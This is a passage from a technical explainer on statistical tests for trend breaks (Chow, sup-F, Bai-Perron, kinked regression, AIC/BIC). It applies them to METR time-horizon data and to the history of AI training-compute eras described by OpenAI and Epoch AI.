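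Whether GPT-3.5 belongs in the series depends on its date. METR tested a version that Epoch AI's table dates to September 2023, when its time horizon of 0.60 minutes was far behind GPT-4's. But Epoch AI's table of ECI scores dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, when it would have been a record. With the earlier date, it falls well below the line through the other early models, which makes the early era noisier and cuts F to 2.9. The highest F in the series is then 4.0, for a break between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, where the slope falls from 3.4 doublings a year to 2.2. Adding this one model therefore changes the most likely break from an acceleration to a slowdown, but the early era before that slowdown contains only two models.

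Grok 4 (110 minutes, July 2025) and Claude Opus 4.1 (114 minutes, August 2025) also set records, but Grok 4 held the record for four weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for two days. A strict frontier series would include both models. They add little information about the slope because they lie between o3 and GPT-5 in both date and time horizon. But including them raises F to 5.6, just below the sup-F threshold, because they fall close to the later line and so reduce the estimated noise. This lower estimate is reasonable only if their errors are independent of their neighbours' errors.

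### Correlated errors

Suppose someone accidentally enters each of the 13 models twice. The fitted lines stay the same and every RSS doubles, but n − 2k rises from 9 to 22. F therefore rises from 4.9 to 11.9, well above the 1% sup-F threshold of 7.8, although the duplicates add no information. Duplicates are the extreme case of correlated errors. Whenever neighbouring errors are similar, the series contains less information than its number of points suggests, and F is too large.

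Correlation also creates patterns that look like breaks. If one reading is too high and the next few tend to be as well, the series drifts above its trend for a while. Separate lines can follow that drift closely, which leaves little scatter around them. The test then underestimates the noise, and the drift registers as a real change.

In another chapter of Hackl's volume, Walter Krämer calculated how often the Chow test gives false alarms on a time trend with 20 readings when each error carries over a fixed share of the previous one. For a line with both a starting level and a slope, a test meant to give 5% false alarms gave substantially more when that share was large and positive. For a line forced through zero, tested for a break after the 15th reading, the false-alarm rate approached 100% as the share approached one. Krämer concluded that analysts should trust the Chow test only when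 they have reason to think the errors are independent.

METR's errors are unlikely to be independent. All its models attempt the same tasks, so a mislabelled group of two-hour tasks, for example, would distort the results of every model whose time horizon is near two hours. Successive models from one company may share strengths that suit the tasks unusually well. Selecting only records also makes the errors dependent, because an estimate that is too high by chance raises the level the next record must exceed.

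Economists often estimate the carry-over from the residuals and subtract it before testing. Krämer mentions cases in which this made the evidence for a break much weaker. The correction works less well here, because the models come out at irregular intervals and 13 residuals are too few to measure a correlation accurately. A simple check is to keep one model per company per year, or one per half-year, and see whether the result stays the same.

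### Replacing the standard thresholds

Even with independent errors, a threshold of 5.9 is only a rough guide for this example, because it comes from a calculation for very large samples. Hansen warns that the sup-F type of test finds far too many breaks in small samples.

Andrews's theory also assumes that the explanatory variable behaves the same way throughout the series. In a trend line, that variable is the calendar date, which always increases, and Hansen notes that trends require a different theory. The uneven spacing of the models adds to the problem. In the example, only two models come before GPT-4, which appears 55% of the way through the period covered.

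A computer simulation avoids these problems by calculating a threshold for the actual dates. For the 13-model example, it would work as follows:

1. Keep the 13 release dates, but replace each time horizon with random noise from a normal distribution. There is no need to add a trend, because adding the same line to every reading leaves F unchanged. The size of the noise doesn't matter either, since it cancels out.
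2. Calculate F for all ten splits and record the largest.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The value that 5% of the recorded maxima exceed is the threshold, and the share that exceed 4.86 is the p-value, the probability of so large a sup-F if there is no break.

The simulation must repeat everything the analyst did. If the analyst also tried several starting years or several rules for including models, the simulation should do the same for each random series and keep the best result.

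Some limits can be calculated without running it. The threshold must be above 4.26, the value for a single date. It cannot be above 10.1, because the statistic for each of the ten splits exceeds 10.1 only 0.5% of the time, so the chance that at least one does is at most 5%. By the same reasoning, the p-value for the example is between 3.7% and 37%. These limits are exact if the noise is independent, normal and equally large throughout.

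A bootstrap avoids assuming that the noise is equal at every date by estimating its size from the data. Hansen introduced a version for break tests, the fixed-regressor bootstrap, in *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models* (1998; journal version 2000). It keeps the dates fixed and draws a random value for each one, with a standard deviation equal to the size of that date's residual, so dates with large residuals get noisier simulated readings. The method also allows for trends in the explanatory variable.

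The standard theory and the bootstrap can give very different p-values. In his lectures, Hansen tested a seven-parameter model of US economic growth for a break, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The standard theory gave a p-value of 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a break. The bootstrap gave 0.106, which is not significant even at the 10% level. The series had about 200 readings, many more than any frontier series in AI.

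*Testing Parameter Stability* reports that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when the explanatory variables change slowly or the noise is uneven. It also reports that a "wild" bootstrap, which preserves differences in the noise between readings, does well in a wide range of cases.

Hansen's version still requires uncorrelated errors. An analyst who suspects correlation can build it into the simulation, for instance by correlating each model's noise with the previous model's, more strongly the closer their release dates are. Since the true correlation is unknown, it is worth trying several values and reporting how strong the correlation would have to be for the break to stop being statistically significant.

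A sup-F below its threshold does not show that the trend is unchanged. The test is designed to limit false alarms, and with 13 noisy readings it will often miss a moderate acceleration. According to Stata's manual, alternatives that combine the statistics from all dates, instead of taking only the largest, have much more power. But they don't always give lower p-values. In the manual's example, a model of US interest rates, the supremum test gives a p-value of 0.044 and the average test 0.147. An analyst should choose which test to use before seeing the results, for the same reason as with the date.

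## Dating several breaks and deciding how many there are

A long series may contain more than one break, and a test for a single break can miss some combinations, such as two breaks that leave the last era on the same trend as the first (Casini and Perron, 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*). The Bai-Perron method searches for several break dates at once and helps to decide how many breaks there are.

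### How the method finds the dates

Bai and Perron (1995) presented the theory in *Estimating and testing linear models with multiple structural changes*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1998. In *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (2003), they showed how to compute the answer quickly.

The analyst first chooses a minimum era length, h, then fits a separate line to every stretch of the series that is at least that long. A series of n readings contains n(n + 1)/2 stretches, which is 91 for the 13 frontier models in the METR example. Of these, 66 contain at least three models.

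Next, the analyst looks for the combination of stretches that covers the whole series with the lowest total RSS. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. There are about 2.5 billion ways to divide 200 readings at five dates, but those readings contain only 20,100 stretches. Dynamic programming, a technique that builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones, avoids most of the work. Wherever the final break falls, the best overall division must also divide the readings before it in the best way. Kim and Qu (2026), in *Rbreak*, give the recursion, which in simpler notation is

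best(r, m) = minimum over j of [best(r − 1, j) + RSS(j + 1, m)]

Here best(r, m) is the lowest RSS for the first m readings with r breaks, and RSS(j + 1, m) is the RSS of one line through readings j + 1 to m. The final break comes just after reading j, and j ranges from r × h to m − h so that every era has at least h readings. The program solves the one-break problem for each possible m, uses those answers to solve the two-break problem, and so on.

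The table shows the last step for the 13 models, with two breaks and a minimum of three models per era.

| Last model before the final break | Lowest RSS up to that model, with one break | RSS of the final era | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.314 | 0.423 | 0.737 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 0.330 | 0.415 | 0.745 |
| o1 | 0.361 | 0.391 | 0.752 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.412 | 0.328 | 0.740 |
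| o3 | 0.609 | 0.324 | 0.933 |

The division with the lowest total, 0.737, has breaks after GPT-4 and after o1-preview. Its three eras have slopes of 2.02, 1.66 and 2.65 doublings a year, which looks like a slowdown followed by an acceleration. But another division, with a total of 0.740, fits almost equally well, and we can't tell from the data which is right. In this second division, the slopes are 2.02, 2.03 and 2.11. The speed of progress barely changes, and the line instead drops at GPT-4 Turbo and jumps at o3.

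Searching for breaks one at a time can miss the best pair of dates. Fixing the best single break, in January 2024, and then searching for a second gives an RSS of at least 0.890, well above the 0.737 from choosing both dates jointly, because the best pair does not include January 2024. In many models, adding breaks one at a time still leads to the right dates as data accumulate, but Casini and Perron report that Yang (2017) showed this fails for breaks in a linear trend.

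The minimum era length also affects the break dates, and choosing it involves the same trade-off as trimming. According to Hall, Osborn and Sakkas (2017), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of the Residual Sum of Squares*, economists usually set it at 10%, 15% or 20% of the sample, and eras can safely be shorter when the errors are independent with equal variance. For 13 models, that means a minimum of two or three. Raising the minimum from three models to four moves the first break from 2023 to about January 2024, and the second from autumn 2024 to spring 2025.

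### Testing for one more break

The search gives the best dates for any given number of breaks, but the analyst still has to choose the number. Bai and Perron's sequential method starts with no breaks and tests whether adding one is justified. If it is, the method searches each of the two resulting eras for another break and accepts the one that lowers the RSS most, provided the reduction is large enough. The analyst then recalculates all the dates jointly and repeats the test until it finds no further break. The threshold rises with the number of eras, because each new era is another place where noise could resemble a break.

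Casini and Perron warn against applying this sequence of tests mechanically, since it can stop too early. When two breaks offset each other, the test for one break may detect neither, which ends the search. They recommend beginning with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, typically five. If that test detects a change, the analyst can start the sequence from one break instead of none.

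For the 13 models, the sequence of tests ends at the first one, because the sup-F of 4.86 is below its threshold. Even an analyst who accepted a break in January 2024 would find no support for another, since the best additional break has an F of only 0.4.

### How precisely the data date a break

A confidence interval for a break date shows how far noise could have moved the estimate. If an analyst places the break a few readings too late, the readings between the true date and the chosen one are fitted to the wrong line, and each one raises the RSS, on average, by the squared gap between the two lines at that point. But if noise happens to push some of those readings far enough towards the wrong line, the wrong date fits better than the true one.

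In large samples, RSS behaves like a random walk that drifts upwards as the candidate date moves away from the true date in either direction. The estimated date is where RSS is lowest. Analysts estimate the size of the break and the noise, use them to calculate the distribution of the lowest point's location, and read the confidence interval from that distribution. The formula in Hall and colleagues' 2017 paper implies that the interval's width is proportional to the variance of the noise divided by the square of the break's size. With the same noise, a break half as large therefore has an interval four times as wide.

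A change of slope without a jump is harder to date, because the two lines meet at the break and separate slowly. If the slope rises from 1.83 to 2.65 doublings a year, the new trend is only 0.2 doublings above the old one after three months. The usual error in a time horizon is about half a doubling, so the readings closest to the break help little in dating it. With a smaller change of slope, the lines take even longer to separate by more than this error.

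The standard intervals are also too narrow for small breaks, according to Casini and Perron. Elliott and Müller's alternative intervals contain the true date about as often as they should, but they can be very long, sometimes covering the whole sample. The usual theory also assumes that breaks become smaller as the sample grows, which is a poor approximation for a change in a linear trend. In simulations by Bai and Perron, cited by Grønneberg, Hermansen and Hjort (2014) in *Estimation, Inference and Model Selection for Jump Regression Models*, the intervals were adequate unless the break was very large or too small for the tests to detect. In *Validating multiple structural change models*, Zeileis and Kleiber could not reproduce some of the intervals in Bai and Perron's published examples, apparently because of numerical problems in the original software.

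The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. A forum commenter reported the results of a sup-F test, also called a QLR test, on its records. The strongest break was at the 12th record, which coincided with a switch to FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention. Later records brought smaller improvements.

### Separate lines or a kink

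The Bai-Perron method fits each era independently, so the lines need not meet. Hinge regression makes them meet. For one break, its formula is

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − s)

where s is the break date, b is the slope before it and c is the change of slope. The last term is zero until the break and then grows from zero, so the line bends without jumping.

Separate lines allow the level to change abruptly, as it might after a sudden technical advance or a revision of the benchmark. They also allow it to fall, as it implausibly did in the Chow test for January 2024. A kink suits a change in the growth rate alone, for instance if developers began increasing their spending faster.

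Choosing the wrong model can make a trend appear to change when it didn't. Separate lines fit the level-shift series from earlier (0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8) exactly, with a slope of 1 on both sides of the jump. The best fit with a single kink has a slope of 1.6 up to the fifth reading and 1 after it, which wrongly suggests a slowdown.

The Bai-Perron algorithm cannot fit kinks. Kim and Qu explain that it needs to calculate each segment's RSS independently, but a line that must meet its neighbour depends on that neighbour's fit. The software company Estima gives the same warning in its help page for the method.

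Muggeo (2008) describes *segmented*, an R package that fits trends with kinks by successive approximation. The user guesses a break date, and the program fits two lines that may have a gap between them at that date. To close the gap, the program moves the date by the size of the gap divided by the change in slope, then refits the lines, repeating this until the gap is nearly zero. It can settle on a date that fits better than nearby dates but is not the best overall, so Muggeo suggests trying several starting guesses.

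The same division gives the uncertainty of the date:

standard error of the date = standard error of the gap / size of the slope change

For the 13 models, the best-fitting kink is in early October 2024, the same month that Epoch AI found in METR's data. The slope rises from 1.83 to 2.65 doublings a year. The standard error of the gap is 0.31 doublings, and dividing it by the slope change of 0.82 gives a standard error of 0.38 years for the date. The 95% interval is about nine months either way, from January 2024 to July 2025. A sharper bend is easier to date. With half the change of slope and the same noise, the interval would be 18 months either way. In Muggeo's example of Down syndrome births, the risk is nearly flat for younger mothers and rises steeply for older ones. The break is estimated at age 31.1, with a standard error of 0.7 years.

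These intervals assume that a kink exists. According to Muggeo, when there is no kink, ordinary tests of the slope change give false alarms three to five times as often as they should. The package therefore uses a test based on Davies's work.

### Why more eras always fit better

Suppose a quantity doubles every period, so its true values over nine periods, counted in doublings, are 1 to 9. Errors of at most one doubling turn these into readings of 0, 3, 3, 3, 5, 7, 6, 9 and 9. The table shows the best fit for each number of eras when every era must contain at least three readings.

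| Eras | RSS | Slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 4.99 | 1.50, 1.17 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.50, 2.00, 1.50 |

(With two eras, putting the break after the third reading or after the sixth gives the same RSS. The table shows the earlier break.)

The residual sum of squares (RSS) falls with each added era, although all the readings come from one trend. With three eras, every slope is at least 50% too steep, because the fitted lines drop between eras and then climb again. Two periods after the last reading, the single line's forecast is 1.3 times the true value, and the forecast from the last of the three eras is 2.8 times it.

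Part of the fall in the residual sum of squares (RSS) from adding breaks is predictable. A straight line has two parameters, and each lowers the expected RSS by the variance of the noise, σ². With 13 readings and no real break, the RSS averages 11σ² for one line, 9σ² for two and 7σ² for three, if the analyst chose the dates in advance. Searching for the best dates lowers these averages further.

### AIC and BIC

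Information criteria offset this advantage by adding a penalty for each parameter. The analyst calculates a score for each number of breaks and chooses the lowest. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the BIC:

AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2p

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + p × ln(n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and p is the number of parameters. The BIC's penalty per parameter grows with the sample, from 2.6 for 13 readings to 5.3 for 200, while the AIC's stays at 2. *Structural Break Inference using Information Criteria* (Hall, Osborn and Sakkas, 2013) shows that, under its assumptions, the BIC finds the right number of breaks given enough data, while the AIC can still find too many. Sequential tests at a fixed significance level can also find too many, because some chance of a false alarm always remains.

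With m breaks there are m + 1 separate straight lines, each with a starting level and a slope, so p includes 2(m + 1) parameters for them. How much to add to p for the m break dates is disputed.

### How many parameters a break date is worth

The simplest approach is to count each break date as one parameter, since it is one estimated number. Yao (1988) did this in a version of the BIC. Ninomiya calculated in *Information criterion for Gaussian change-point model* (2005) that each date should count as three parameters in the AIC. Hall, Osborn and Sakkas applied the count of three to ordinary regressions in *Inference on structural breaks using information criteria* (2013).

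Their 2017 paper derives the number three from the random walks on either side of the true date. Moving the break earlier or later than its true date can lower the RSS by chance, and the best reduction in each direction averages 2σ². The search keeps the larger of the two, which averages 3σ². An ordinary coefficient lowers the expected RSS by σ², so a searched date improves the fit, on average, as much as three coefficients do.

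Grønneberg and colleagues also conclude that the ordinary AIC and BIC formulas do not suit jumps, and they derive separate criteria for jumps instead of adjusting the parameter count. The usual derivations rely on estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution in large samples. Errors in the estimated date of a jump don't follow one, and they shrink faster than errors in the estimated levels as data accumulate.

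Bai and Perron found that the ordinary BIC can detect false breaks. In simulations, counting each break date as three parameters made these much less common. Casini and Perron prefer sequential tests to information criteria because of Bai and Perron's 2006 simulations, which predate Hall and colleagues' modified criteria. Those criteria performed well overall in a later comparison with sequential testing.

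The figure of three is still only a guide for AI trends. The proof assumes that the explanatory variables do not trend, but in a trend line the explanatory variable is the date, which does. The result is also for large samples. Finally, the proof assumes that the breaks are real, and the sup-F test covers the case with no break.

The date of a kink behaves more like an ordinary parameter than the date of a jump does. Moving a kink slightly changes the fitted values only slightly, whereas moving a jump past a reading shifts that reading to a different line. If the change of slope is real, the error in the kink's date is therefore approximately normal in large samples, and the date counts as one parameter. Muggeo recommends the BIC for choosing the number of kinks.

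For the 13 models, the number of breaks chosen depends on how many parameters each jump date counts as. The table uses the best division into eras for each number of breaks, again with at least three models per era.

| Model | RSS | AIC, date counts as 1 | AIC, date counts as 3 | BIC, date counts as 1 | BIC, date counts as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2.07 | −19.9 | −19.9 | −18.8 | −18.8 |
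| Separate lines, 1 break | 1.00 | −23.4 | −19.4 | −20.6 | −15.4 |
| Separate lines, 2 breaks | 0.74 | −21.3 | −13.3 | −16.8 | −6.5 |
| Separate lines, 3 breaks | 0.64 | −17.1 | −5.1 | −10.9 | 4.5 |
| One kink | 1.08 | −24.3 | – | −22.0 | – |

Among the models with separate lines, one break scores best on both criteria if a break date counts as one parameter, and no break scores best if it counts as three. Adding one break reduces the RSS by 52%. To improve the BIC, the reduction has to be more than 45% if the date counts as one parameter and more than 63% if it counts as three.

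The kink has the best score under both criteria. Its RSS is slightly higher than that of two separate lines, but it has one fewer parameter, even when a jump date counts as only one parameter. This is some evidence for an acceleration without a jump, though it depends on a single AI model, Claude Opus 4.5. Without that model, the BIC is −21.4 for one line and −21.1 for the best kink, so the single line scores slightly better.

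## How the history of training compute was divided into eras

The number of breaks in the METR data is uncertain partly because there are only 13 models. Training compute has a much longer record, with hundreds of estimates going back to the 1950s, and researchers have divided it into eras several times since 2018. The best-known divisions came from looking at charts, and later formal comparisons of fits gave different dates.

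### Two eras and a 3.4-month doubling time

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the training compute of 15 AI systems. The series ran from AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two graphics processors (GPUs) in under a week, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports 300,000-fold growth since 2012 and a doubling time of 3.4 months. (The post originally gave 3.5 months, according to the passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.)

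Measurement error was a minor problem. Amodei and Hernandez used the two estimation methods described earlier, whose results for AlexNet differed by only 7%. They aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value, which is a small error in a series that doubled 18 times.

The choice of systems mattered more. Amodei and Hernandez picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, and their series ended with the one that used the most. AlphaGo Zero appeared 61 months after AlexNet, and a line through these two systems alone also gives a doubling time of 3.4 months. If AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute even for a leading system, the fitted trend was too steep.

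The post described four eras, based on the hardware that researchers used. Before 2012 they rarely used GPUs, from 2012 to 2014 they typically used one to eight, and from 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100. After that, specialised chips and new training methods allowed far more processors to work in parallel. The eras explain how compute grew, but the last three don't differ in growth rate, because a single trend covers everything from 2012 onwards.

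The two eras that people usually cite come from a later addendum, which extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years until 2012 and 3.4 months afterwards. The 2012 date came from inspecting the chart, without a test or a comparison with other dates. The original series also began in 2012, so the break falls where the two datasets were joined, and the older estimates are meant to be right only to the order of magnitude. These problems cannot explain a sevenfold change in slope, but they are a reason to treat the exact year with caution.

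### What the 3.4-month line predicted

The growth had probably already stopped by the time OpenAI's post came out. OpenAI warned that past trends were not enough to predict how long it would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to the chart and found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Continuing the trend would have required a training run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

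In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) extrapolated the line to later years, measuring compute in petaFLOPS-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). For the day of GPT-3's release, the line predicted a largest model of 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, but GPT-3 used about 3,600. For the end of 2021, it predicted over a million petaFLOPS-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. By June 2026, a single training run would have cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that point would have been delayed only until May 2027.

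Lohn and Musser nevertheless described the 3.4-month trend as continuing more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. A shortfall of 2.5 doublings is easy to overlook on a chart that spans 19 doublings, but it changes the slope substantially. Compute doubled every 4.8 months from AlexNet to GPT-3.

The table extends the line from Lohn and Musser's figure of 20,000 petaFLOPS-days and compares it with estimates for later models.

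| Model | Released | 3.4-month line, FLOP | Estimated compute, FLOP | Line divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 80 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 9.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 190 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 940 |

Compute kept growing exponentially. From GPT-3 to Grok 4 it grew about 4.2-fold a year, doubling every 5.8 months. The forecast was based on a doubling time of 3.4 months, so within eight years of the post it was wrong by a factor of almost a thousand.

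### Three eras and the 2010 break

Epoch AI's 2022 paper, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, used 123 "milestone" models published between 1952 and 2022. Each model had to advance the state of the art and meet at least one test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. The selection was subjective for models from 2020 onwards, because they had had little time to collect citations. The paper divides the data as follows.

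| Era | Models | Slope, powers of ten per year | Doubling time, months | 95% interval, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 0.2 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 |
| Deep Learning, 2010–2022 (regular-scale models) | 72 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-Scale, September 2015–2022 (large-scale models) | 16 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 |

Sevilla and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the models 1,000 times and multiplying each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two. They treated the era boundaries as fixed, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about when the eras began and ended.

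The paper dates the start of the era to 2010 mostly on historical grounds, not from a test or a search. It reports no visible discontinuity and calls the start of the era unclear. Researchers were already training neural networks on GPUs by 2006, although many people date deep learning from AlexNet in 2012. By 2010, some networks had as many as nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, and deep networks had beaten earlier methods at recognising handwritten digits. Speech-recognition researchers also came to accept deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

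As a check, Sevilla and colleagues repeated the fits with a boundary at 2012. The doubling time after the boundary was 5.7 months instead of 5.6, and the doubling time before it was 19.6 months instead of 21.3. The growth rates therefore hardly depend on which of the two years is used, although the check does not establish which year is right.

The levels of the fitted lines are more informative. If growth sped up without a jump, the lines should meet at the boundary between eras. With all models included, the later line starts about five times higher than the earlier one ends if the boundary is 2010, and about 30 times higher if it is 2012. Extended backwards, the later line meets the earlier one in about 2008 with either boundary, or in about 2009 if the large-scale models are left out. A change in growth rate without a jump would therefore probably fall slightly before both of the paper's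 dates, although only seven models in the sample come from 2010 and 2011.

Growth almost certainly sped up, since the slope rose nearly fourfold and the two intervals are far apart. It is less clear whether the change was sudden. When Epoch AI revisited the data in 2024, it raised the possibility that growth had been accelerating smoothly over the long run.

### How Epoch AI chose the large-scale group

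The third era is defined differently, by a group of models that used 10 to 100 times more compute than others of the time. A few companies began training these models in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out these models by eye, then looked for a numerical rule that would reproduce their choice.

The rule compares the logarithm of a model's training compute with the average logarithm for models published around the same time. The model's Z-score is its distance from that average, in standard deviations. From 2016 onwards, models with a Z-score of at least 0.76 count as large-scale. The paper gives the comparison window as 1.5 years in one place and two years in another.

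A rule like this cannot show that the large-scale models form a separate group. In any single population that follows a bell curve, 22% of members are at least 0.76 standard deviations above average. In one of the paper's fits, the rule labels 19 of the 79 models from 2016 to 2022 (24%) as large-scale, about as many as it would have selected if there had been no separate group. The rule also cannot date the group's start, since it applies only to the later years.

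Lowering the threshold barely changes the slopes. At 0.76 there are 20 large-scale models with a doubling time of 10.3 months, and at 0.54 there are 32 with a doubling time of 11.6 months. But the paper names 13 models, including Megatron-LM and DALL-E, that could reasonably be put in either category, and its conclusion expresses little confidence in the distinction.

The regular-scale models provide better evidence for two groups. Compute doubled every 5.3 months across all models before 2016 and every 5.9 months among regular-scale models afterwards, so most of the field seems to have continued on the same trend. However, a fit to all 79 later models gives a doubling time of 6.7 months, with an interval of 4.9 to 10.0 months. This is also compatible with no change, so a second group isn't needed to explain the unchanged slope.

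The two trends also could not both have continued. On the fitted lines, large-scale models used about 1,000 times more compute than regular-scale ones at the start and about 30 times more by early 2022. At those rates, the regular-scale line would overtake the large-scale one in about 2027, which is impossible by the definition of the groups. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that the slower growth of the large-scale models might be noise or the result of chip shortages, engineering difficulties or limited budgets.

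### Why a break test does not model the third era

The Chow test and the Bai-Perron method divide the data by date, so they fit one line to all the models released in an era and treat each model's distance from that line as noise. In the three-era account, the Large-Scale Era overlaps with the Deep Learning Era rather than replacing it, so a model from 2018 could belong to either era's trend line, depending on who trained it and with what budget.

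A break test on the combined data could give a misleading result. If a quarter of new models from 2016 onwards use 100 times more compute (6.6 doublings) than the rest, whose trend stays the same, average log compute rises by 1.7 doublings. The test may then detect a level shift, even though the trend did not change for three quarters of the models. If the share of large models instead rises gradually from zero to a quarter, the shift looks like an acceleration. The scatter also grows, which violates the Chow test's assumption of equal variance. In Epoch AI's data, a single line explained 55% of the variation in log compute before 2016 and 33% afterwards.

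A mixture regression suits this situation better. It fits two lines at once and estimates the probability that each model belongs to each line, so nobody has to label the models first. An analyst could then test whether two lines fit better than one, but the usual significance thresholds would not apply, because the second line has no true position if there is only one population. This is another form of the Davies problem. Sevilla and colleagues instead used their fixed threshold to label the models.

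The two populations disappear if the series contains only record-setting models, because only very large models set records after 2015. In the paper's appendix on these models, the fitted line ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in the second era and restarts at 10²¹ or more in the third. If the fit excludes AlphaGo Zero and a related system, AlphaGo Master, compute doubled about as fast after the jump as before it, so the third era is a level shift in the terms used earlier. With the two systems included, the doubling time after the jump is about a year. The paper advises against fitting trends to records because a few outliers tend to dominate them, and this fit has only seven models before the jump.

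### Why compute seemed to double every 3.4 months

Epoch AI's larger dataset gives nearly the same result as OpenAI's for the same years, so the 3.4-month doubling time was not a calculation error. Sevilla and colleagues split the data at December 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero.

| Period | Models | Doubling time, months | Fitted compute at start, FLOP | Fitted compute at end, FLOP |
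|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 10¹⁶ | 10²¹ |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 10²³ |
| Whole period | 93 | 5.7 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10²² |

Compute appears to have doubled faster in each of the two periods than over the whole span. This is possible only because the two fitted lines don't meet. In December 2017, the first line is 20 times higher than the second. In the earlier example of nine noisy readings, fitting separate lines also made each of the three eras look steeper than the true trend. Here, the first period ends just after a run of unusually large game-playing systems, which pull up the end of its line. An analyst in early 2018 had no later models with which to correct that line.

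Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI considered two explanations. The first was a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017. The second was that large-scale models split off from the rest in 2015, and that OpenAI's trend line started among ordinary models and ended among large-scale ones. They preferred the second, partly because Lyzhov had shown that the single fast trend did not extend past 2017 and partly because spending had changed so much. AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million to train, while GPT-3, almost three years later, cost about $4.6 million.

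### Comparisons of fits since 2023

None of these dates came from a Chow, sup-F or Bai-Perron test. The later studies described below don't use these tests either, but they do compare a straight line with lines that bend or break. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, took the models in Epoch AI's dataset that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line with a kink, showing slower growth after about 2017, had a BIC 32 points lower than a straight line. On the scale Lohn uses, a difference above 5 counts as strong evidence.

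The fullest analysis is Epoch AI's 2024 *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which used 333 estimates for models released between 2010 and May 2024, compared with 98 for 2010 to 2022 in the earlier paper. It fitted four shapes to each series: a single line, a line with a kink, two separate lines, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. For the kink and the separate lines, it tried break dates that left at least ten models on each side and kept the one with the lowest BIC. The table gives each shape's BIC minus that of the single line, so a negative number is evidence for the more complicated shape.

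| Series | Kink | Separate lines | Hyperbolic | Date of kink (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models since 2010 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 2.7 | – |
| Top 10 models | −37.9 | −44.2 | 36.7 | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) |
| Top 10, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | −20.9 | −19.2 | 39.1 | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | 10.5 | 12.1 | 10.5 | – |
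| Top 10 language models | −14.9 | −15.5 | 18.7 | June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021) |

"Top 10" means that a model was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. This criterion is looser than the one for the frontier series defined earlier, which contains only models that set a record.

For all notable models, the single line has the best score, with growth of 4.1 times a year (a doubling time of 5.9 months). An ordinary chi-squared test gives the kink a p-value of 0.011, but this overstates the evidence for a break because the test doesn't allow for the search over dates. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the kink beat the single line in 42% of samples, so Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration. The growth rate after the kink had a 90% interval from 3.9 to 107,494 times a year. Some resamples put the kink as late as October 2023, and the few models after that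 date can produce almost any slope.

There is strong evidence that growth in training compute slowed among the top 10 models. The finding does not depend on how the BIC counts the break date. The series has at most 333 models, so counting two extra parameters for the separate lines would raise their BIC by at most 11.6 points, and they would still have the lower BIC with or without the AlphaGo systems. The finding also held when Epoch AI varied the cut-off between the top 5 and the top 20.

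The size of the slowdown is much less certain. When the trend is fitted with a kink and the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, compute grew 3.3-fold a year after the break. Leaving out those two systems raises the rate to 4.2, and fitting separate lines instead of a kink raises it to 4.8. Over five years, forecasts based on the highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of more than six. Epoch AI preferred 4.2 because the two AlphaGo systems used most of their compute to simulate games and had little in common with other modern models.

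The BIC can also favour a break that other methods do not support. For Google DeepMind's top models, separate lines had a BIC 34 points lower than a single line. But in cross-validation, which fits each option to part of the data and tests it on the rest, the single line had the smaller error, and Epoch AI kept it.

The fast trend in language models also did not last. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but much of that growth came from starting at a low base and catching up with other models. Once the largest language models matched the largest models of any kind, in about mid-2020, growth in their compute slowed to around five-fold a year.

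### What became of the three eras

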